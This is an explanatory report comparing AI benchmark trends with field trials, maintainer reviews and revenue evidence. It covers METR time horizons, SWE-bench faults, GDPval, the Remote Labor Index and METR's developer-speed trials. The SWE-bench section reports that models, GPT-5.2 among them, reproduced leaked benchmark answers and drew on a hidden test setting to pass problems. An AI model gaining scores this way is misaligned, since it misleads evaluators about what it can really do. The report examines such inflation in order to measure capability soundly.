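# When AI benchmark scores rise faster than productivity and revenue: which signal should a warning system believe?

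## What do benchmarks, field studies and revenue each measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Field evidence measures what happens when people or firms use AI in their ordinary work. Through 2025 and 2026, benchmark scores climbed steeply, while field evidence mostly showed smaller or later gains and occasionally showed losses. Anyone judging how capable AI systems have become, and whether they are becoming dangerous, needs to know what each kind of evidence measures.

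The disagreement is clearest in programming. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems from open-source software projects. It uses automated checks to test whether each fix works. In spring 2025 the best systems solved about 64% of its problems, as a commenter recalled in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In the same months METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, was running a randomized trial, which assigns AI to people or tasks by chance. Experienced programmers in that trial worked 19% slower with AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, though METR's newer data point towards a speedup.

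### From a test score to the economy

An AI system that scores well on benchmarks can raise national productivity, the value an economy produces per hour worked, only after several steps. The system has to help someone finish a task at work, finished tasks have to add up to more or better output from a firm, and that output has to earn money. Different people measure each step, and some wait much longer for results than others.

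| Step | What people measure | Who measures it | How soon a reading arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system completes | AI developers and outside evaluators such as METR | Days or weeks after evaluators get access to the system |
| Task at work | Time, quantity and quality of single results | Economists, METR, some employers | Months, because a trial has to recruit people and let them work |
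| Firm's output | Finished products, errors, rework | The firm itself, if anyone | Irregularly |
| Revenue | Sales and profit | Company accountants | Usually every quarter or half-year for listed companies |
| National productivity | Output per hour worked | Statistical offices | Typically every quarter, with revisions long afterwards |

How well a benchmark score predicts finished work depends first on how closely the test resembles the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its test tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs lack these properties. They draw on earlier conversations and familiarity with a particular project, and they involve other people. Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work far more than others. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues,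 2026) cites a count in which topics like mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. A rising score could therefore measure programming ability accurately without being informative about most other work.

People may also not use the system. Wan and colleagues had language models simulate workers doing their jobs with a chatbot, and used the simulations to estimate how much time the chatbot would save on each task. For 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings, real workers made little use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This figure is rough because the savings are simulated, but the simulated workers faced believable obstacles, namely privacy constraints and company systems that a chatbot cannot reach.

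Most field studies measure speed uplift, which is how much less time a given task at work takes with AI. Value uplift is how much more worthwhile work a person produces with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they choose, and it can be much smaller. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that was never important to the project. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median reported gain was threefold in speed and, depending on how METR worded the question, between 1.4 and 2 times in value. Both figures are self-reported, the response rate was low, and METR suspects that some of the highest answers are too high.

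A randomized trial avoids the guesswork in such answers, but it is expensive, and METR thinks the cost may rise as working without AI becomes slower relative to working with it. Records of everyday use are cheaper and cover far more kinds of task, but they are subject to selection effects, which are biases caused by differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. For example, people who choose to use AI are probably not typical of everyone else.

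Saving time on a task can fail to raise a firm's output. The Decoder describes a six-month randomized experiment with Microsoft's AI tools across 66 companies and 7,137 office workers, in which active users cut about two hours a week from email. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other work. If a project is waiting for an approval, finishing a draft faster only lengthens the wait. Many firms would also struggle to see a gain because they measure activity rather than output. In a Deloitte survey that The Decoder cites, 60% of executives used indicators such as emails sent to measure productivity.

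Revenue measures different things for firms that use AI and firms that sell it. The revenue of a firm that uses AI also depends on prices, competitors and demand, so the firm may have a good year without being able to credit any of it to AI. The revenue of a firm that sells AI is easier to attribute, but it measures what customers are willing to pay, and they may be paying for an experiment or for a benefit they expect next year. Sellers also often announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of what it goes on to earn. Investors compare such figures with capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips.

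The effect of generative AI is smaller in national statistics than among its users because the statistics also cover people who don't use it. The Decoder reports that, in survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, users of generative AI saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours. Across the whole workforce, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. The researchers estimate that this could raise productivity by about 1.1%, but leave open whether and when the gain will appear in official figures. An effect of that size is hard to detect in statistics that also move with the business cycle and are later revised.

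### The benchmark trend

A score on a single test is difficult to interpret, because solving 64% of one set of problems has no obvious meaning outside that set. To address this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

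To find it, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the AI system on every task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results. Longer tasks have lower success rates, and the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the probability that the system completes a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% time horizon, since putting t = h gives a probability of one half. An 80% horizon comes off the same curve and is much shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, in the figures that tdo took from METR's evaluation.

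The horizon describes how difficult a task is for skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, rather than for established employees. An AI system that completes a two-hour task typically does so several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

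Horizons have still grown quickly. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, published her 2026 forecasts in January, and by March her software forecasts already looked much too conservative to her. More recent accounts of METR's chart put the doubling time at four months.

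The twelve-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. For many of the longest tasks, METR has only an estimate of the human time. Once a system completes nearly every task in the suite, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For this reason, METR has warned next to the chart since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

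In a statistical re-analysis covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found almost no relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI when the task is between 2 and 30 minutes long. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal doublings on METR's chart need not be equal amounts of progress. The chart overstates the pace of progress in the early part of the curve, but beyond about 30 minutes Fithian's results are close to METR's assumption.

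METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but systems did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

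OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. A system with a twelve-hour horizon should complete well over half of the tasks of that length in METR's suite. The comparison is loose because the tasks and systems differ, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved. Still, the completion rate doubled in seven months, so the in-house figures differ from the benchmark more on the level of ability than on whether it is rising.

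The other headline measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A statistical model estimates each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so Epoch can compare systems even if nobody has run them on the same tests. ECI points have no meaning outside the scale, so only differences and rates of growth matter.

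In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October 2026, Fable 5.1's score was 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra was tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). At 14 points a year, the two-point change in Fable 5.1's score equals about seven weeks of progress, so small gaps between leading systems deserve little weight.

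The newest estimate of this kind covers one company, Anthropic. On 5 November METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveat that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI gives a similar caveat about its own evidence of acceleration, which comes mostly from programming and mathematics. Developers have trained their systems heavily in both fields because a computer can check the answers.

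### Misses, false alarms and three explanations

A warning system is any arrangement that alerts people to a dangerous AI capability while they still have time to act. Suppose a government office has to decide whether a new AI system can break into hospital networks without human help. Staying silent when the system can do this is a miss, and having hospitals disconnect their networks for a week when it can't is a false alarm. An office that demands stronger evidence before it warns anyone will raise fewer false alarms but, with the same tests, miss more real dangers.

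Delay also matters, because a correct warning is of little use to the hospital if it arrives after the break-in. Benchmark results arrive first, but they are also the furthest removed from what happens outside a test. Revenue and productivity figures record real events, but they arrive late and reflect many things unrelated to AI.

How the office should weigh benchmarks, field studies and revenue depends on why they disagree. The delay explanation is that the capability is real and its effects at work are still to come. The overstatement explanation, which Naam defends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that benchmarks overstate AI's useful ability. The different-questions explanation is that benchmarks and field evidence measure different things and can both be right.

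## Does work that passes a benchmark meet real standards?

If benchmarks overstate AI's useful ability, the people who would have to use its work should reject some of the work that passes them. Programming is a convenient place to check this because open-source projects already have such people, called maintainers, who run a project and decide which changes go into it. A contributor sends them a pull request, a proposed change that others review before they merge (accept) it. SWE-bench replaces this review with automated tests.

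### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much of the passing work maintainers would accept. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI systems, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests covered 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had screened for faults. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written a change. They either accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR told them to overlook missing tests, though a project would normally require tests, so the review was lenient towards AI in that respect.

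Maintainers don't always accept good work either. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written for the same problems and that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a system's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. This assumes that maintainers turn down good AI work as often as good human work. With only 47 changes, the 68% could also easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction, which would put the adjusted score in this example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

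After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

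Some of the rejected changes were poor in quality, such as being wordy or breaking the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the problem at all, a failure the tests are supposed to catch. The reasons for rejection differed between systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing changes that the maintainers found did not work. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing changes, 61 and 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality.

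How much these rejections matter depends on what the code is for. A firm that has to maintain the code for years will care about its style. For the office in the hospital example, only rejections of code that doesn't work are relevant to its decision, because an untidy program that breaks into a network is as dangerous as a tidy one.

If the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates stayed the same size, anyone could subtract it from each new score. A widening gap would be worse, because benchmarks would then overstate the pace of progress as well as the level. METR found that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error of 5.5 leaves zero just inside the usual 95% range. When METR counted only systems that were the best available at their release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the figure fell to 4.1 with a standard error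 of 12.1, so the range runs from a gap that shrinks by 20 points a year to one that grows by 28. The results also varied by project, with the gap widening in Sphinx and pytest and narrowing in scikit-learn. A trend line through five systems can't establish whether the gap is widening, and METR itself calls the evidence weak.

METR also converted both pass rates into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The problems in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length, so METR had to extrapolate, and it trusts only the finding that the difference is large. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed fixed, work that maintainers accept would lag the benchmark trend by about 2.6 doublings. That is about eleven months if horizons double every four months, or a year and a half if they double every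 seven.

The lag could also be shorter, because the AI systems in the study worked under harder conditions than human contributors do. Each system had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person can revise a pull request that reviewers send back. METR thinks it likely that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the systems can do. The newest system it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old. In other respects the study may overstate what AI can do. The human-written fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. METR adds that its result makes the 2025 slowdown trial slightly less surprising, since a passing change may still need work from the programmer. Inside a firm, colleagues would have to sort acceptable changes from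 unacceptable ones, as the four maintainers did in this study.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would also have rejected. A side check on 27 problems gave some support for this, since the tests had rejected valid work on only one. But METR had not chosen those problems at random, and an audit OpenAI had published in February found many more such faults.

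OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests for the code-checking tool pylint looks for a function called get_annotation. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description had left out.

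The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the recent slowdown in scores may have had more to do with the benchmark than with the systems. If maintainers would have accepted some of the work that failed the tests, METR's figure of 24.2 points is also somewhat too high. It is unclear by how much, since maintainers can reject code that works.

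METR's and OpenAI's findings are compatible because they reviewed different samples. METR mostly reviewed work that had passed, and the only possible error in a pass is that it was undeserved. OpenAI was bound to find mostly undeserved failures because it reviewed problems that a system had often failed. Nobody has reviewed a random sample of passes and failures together, so the net error in a SWE-bench Verified score is unknown.

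OpenAI also found that systems had seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train AI systems on public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not. The setting came from the release notes of Django, a toolkit for building websites. A memorized answer raises a score without making the system better at fixing a new bug, and it helps most where the tests are faulty. OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming tests for its systems' failures, but this evidence counts against its own system's successes. OpenAI has stopped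 reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Software engineers marked 249 as broken, while a review that relied mainly on AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 200. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults, but other tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this second fault as the most common one in 9.4% of all the problems, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

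OpenAI counts about 30% of the problems as broken, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on some of them. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, so the final score is unreliable. Most of the 57-point rise still probably reflects better programming, because the problems stayed the same for those eight months and OpenAI saw fewer and milder signs of memorized answers than in SWE-bench Verified.

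### Success half the time

A benchmark with perfect tests could still mislead if its headline figure is based on a success rate that users would not accept. GPT-5's time horizon is 137 minutes at the usual 50% success rate, but 25 minutes at 80%.

Many jobs need more than 80%. The curve from the previous section gives an idea of what happens then. Setting p = 0.8 at t = 25 minutes and h = 137 minutes gives

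β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.81

and with that value the curve reaches a success rate of 95% at a task length of about four minutes. This is an extrapolation and should not be read as a measurement, especially since Fithian found that length hardly predicts difficulty for tasks this short. It does show how quickly the usable tasks shrink as the standard rises.

The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. A system that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 80% of the time completes all ten in 11% of attempts, unless somebody catches the errors along the way. If errors are obvious, as when a program crashes, the user can try again, and a 50% success rate may be good enough. But retrying doesn't help with tasks the system always fails, which for GPT-5 were about a third of those around two hours long. If errors are hard to see, someone has to check every result, which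 can take up much of the time the system saved.

Even so, the trend remains. If the curve stays equally steep, the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon and stays about two and a half doublings behind it. With a doubling time of four months, systems would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about ten months after systems first reached it at 50%.

### Tests built from paid work

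Two benchmarks are designed to resemble paid work, but GPT-5.5 scored very differently on them. OpenAI built GDPval around occupations that matter to the US economy. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same system scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

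| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them for the benchmark | Freelancers sold the developers their past projects |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | Evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and that it is at least as good as the professional's |
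| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Latest score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, OpenAI's own figure) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

For GDPval, OpenAI picked nine industries that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Wan and colleagues write that it favoured the occupations with the largest total pay in each industry. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that it kept those whose work is at least 60% non-physical. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and a client's request.

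The Remote Labor Index has the advantage of testing AI on real projects that professionals have already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought past projects from freelancers, each with its brief, input files and finished result. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was probably easy because most of the AI's work at launch was far below standard.

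To explain why one system scores 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and to AI's weakness with images and sound. Length seems to be the lesser reason. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the Remote Labor Index do not fall as the human time rises, and if anything they rise slightly, so it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon from the results. The kind of output probably matters more. The developers left out work that evaluators could not easily judge on a web page, such as back-end programming, which skewed the benchmark towards design, video and 3D models.

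The failures fit this reading. When the benchmark launched, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's results, missing or truncated parts in 35.7% and corrupt files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts made with code. Many failures occurred because the systems could not inspect what they had made. More recently, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match it.

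Both benchmarks give the system a complete brief and grade the result, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need teamwork or contact with the client. Neither score therefore measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but mainly as help with isolated tasks. On that view, the scores of 84.9% and 6.3% can both be accurate, and they support the different-questions explanation more than either of the other explanations.

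Newer systems don't always do better on such work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI systems, runs its own version of GDPval and rates the results on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it scored six points higher on the firm's overall index. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a judge would prefer the older system's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

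On the Remote Labor Index, the best system completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025, equivalent to six out of 240, and Claude Fable 5 has since completed 15.8%, equivalent to 38. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, both give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Some of this sixfold rise comes from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized drafts until the first had improved them.

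The change in conditions can't explain all of the rise in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software and scored only 4%. Under the newest conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 nearly twice that, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. A warning system based on the 2.5% score would have underestimated what AI could do with proper tools, and its operators would have had less than a year to notice the mistake.

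Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the 3.3% success rate that human evaluators found across four older systems, then used it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where humans passed 8.33%. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. The results suggest that automated grading can become more generous as systems improve. They are more direct evidence of this than METR's trend, but they come from only two systems and one judge.

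The same problem affects the broadest attempt to test AI on economic work. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan and colleagues built tests for all 1,016 occupations in a US government database, while GDPval covers 44. They took some questions from real conversations with chatbots and had a language model write the rest. They estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval. A language model also judges the answers. On average, the rankings of AI systems had a correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings are useful for comparing systems in occupations that no other benchmark covers, but the ten systems tested all date from 2025 or earlier. The experience with the AI judge is also a reason to trust the rankings more than the scores themselves.

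Wan and colleagues' estimates of the time AI could save were lower when they examined jobs in more detail. A common method gives a language model a list of things AI can do and asks how much they would speed up each task. By that method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 68.7% of occupations. In Wan and colleagues' simulations, which go through each task step by step, the share fell to 46.6%, partly because many tasks involve live conversation or constant monitoring. Both figures are a language model's estimates.

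## Did AI tools slow experienced developers, and do they still?

The maintainers' rejections show that AI's code often needs more work, but programmers who use AI may still finish sooner. To find out, researchers have to time programmers on comparable work with and without AI. Early trials found large gains, but in METR's 2025 trial experienced programmers took longer with AI. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't trust the result.

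### Trials before 2025

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 trial of 95 freelance programmers. About half, chosen at random, got GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone had to write the same toy web server, and twelve automated tests showed when it worked. Among those who finished, the Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the other group 161, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

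The toy server was closer to a benchmark problem than to everyday programming work. Later trials measured output on real work at companies. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. Productivity rose by 26% on average, but most of the gain went to junior programmers, and senior programmers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) adds that this trial measured output by counting pull requests. Programmers can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

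### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran their own trial at METR between February and June 2025, using real tasks and measuring time instead of output. Sixteen programmers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

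Each programmer first listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. Because the task had already been defined, nobody could favor AI by picking easier work for it or by splitting one job into several. If AI was allowed, the programmer could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best systems at the time. After doing the work, the programmer submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent before and after the review. METR could check these reports against screen recordings.

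The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

A plain comparison of the two averages would have given 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Before the coin flip, the programmers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

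log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. The constants α and δ describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. β then compares tasks that looked equally hard in advance. Since the equation uses logarithms, AI multiplies the time by e^β, and the percentage change is

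S = e^β − 1

An increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The interval only just excludes zero, and it becomes somewhat wider if the calculation also allows for the small number of programmers. But the slowdown also appeared in several checks. On tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% by the programmers' own reports. It was 21% after excluding everyone who had failed to finish an assigned task. Three quarters of the programmers were slower with AI. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these people down, but much weaker evidence about how much.

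### Why AI cost them time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. One was the programmers' experience, since they lost more time on kinds of task they had done before. Another was that much of their knowledge of the project was not written down. One programmer explained that the AI had no information showing that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. A third cause was the size and complexity of the projects, in which the AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code.

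The fourth cause was unreliable output. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. On tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The last cause was optimism. The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so they could have avoided the loss if they had noticed it. All of this evidence comes from small subgroups and interviews, and the authors describe it as suggestive.

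The first two causes support the explanation that the benchmark and the trial address different questions. METR's time horizon compares an AI system with skilled people who are new to a project, while this trial measured how much AI helps people who have known a project for years. A system could outperform the newcomers and still slow the experts down. An attacker in an unfamiliar hospital network is in the newcomer's position, so the slowdown should not reassure the office that has to warn hospitals.

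Unreliable output fits the overstatement explanation better. In a preliminary check, Becker and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in several of the same projects, could often get the core of a task right. But its changes typically lacked tests or documentation, or broke style rules, much like those that maintainers rejected in METR's later study.

Inexperience with AI tools may have contributed to the slowdown, but there is little evidence for this. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The one participant who seemed to have more than 50 hours of practice was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told METR that they had also had more than 100 hours of practice before the study. That participant had been slower with AI, and counting both brings the estimated speedup for practised users to about zero.

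The authors did not claim that AI slows most programmers or people in other occupations. They thought AI could well save time on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, and that later systems might speed up the developers in the trial. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, said in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that time savings are only one aspect of productivity.

### Felt speed and measured speed

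Almost everyone whom METR asked got the direction wrong, including the programmers after they had done the work.

| Who estimated it | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| The programmers, before each task | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

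The programmers' forecasts were off by 43 percentage points. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than expected (1.19 / 0.76 ≈ 1.56). Months of experience hardly corrected the error. Rush told Davison that the study does not fully explain the error. Working with AI may feel faster because it is less tiring. Some participants said that it took less effort, while others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

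The programmers could apparently rank tasks by how much AI would help, even though they were wrong about its average effect. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected to save less.

Participants in the Copilot trial underestimated how much it helped, guessing an average gain of 35% when the measured gain was 55.8%. Researchers therefore can't correct such guesses by assuming that people always overestimate AI's help by a similar amount. The average guess was the same among people who had used Copilot and people who had only watched a one-minute video about it, so the guesses may have reflected expectations more than experience.

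Lines of code can also be a misleading measure of productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, went back to the 2025 data for the ten programmers who had completed tasks both with and without access to AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, even though the trial found that allowing AI made tasks take longer.

### The second trial

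METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a programming job with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome. The trial covered 57 programmers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers had taken part in the first trial, and 47 were new.

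| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

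The plus and minus signs in these results have confused readers. METR (2026) writes of "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for a slowdown. Domenic, who took part in the first trial, gave its interval with minus signs, although METR had reported an increase in time. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrects posts claiming that the new study had found an 18% productivity boost. That number comes from ten people, and METR does not trust it. It also refers to time saved, and someone who needs 18% less time for each task gets about 22% more done per hour.

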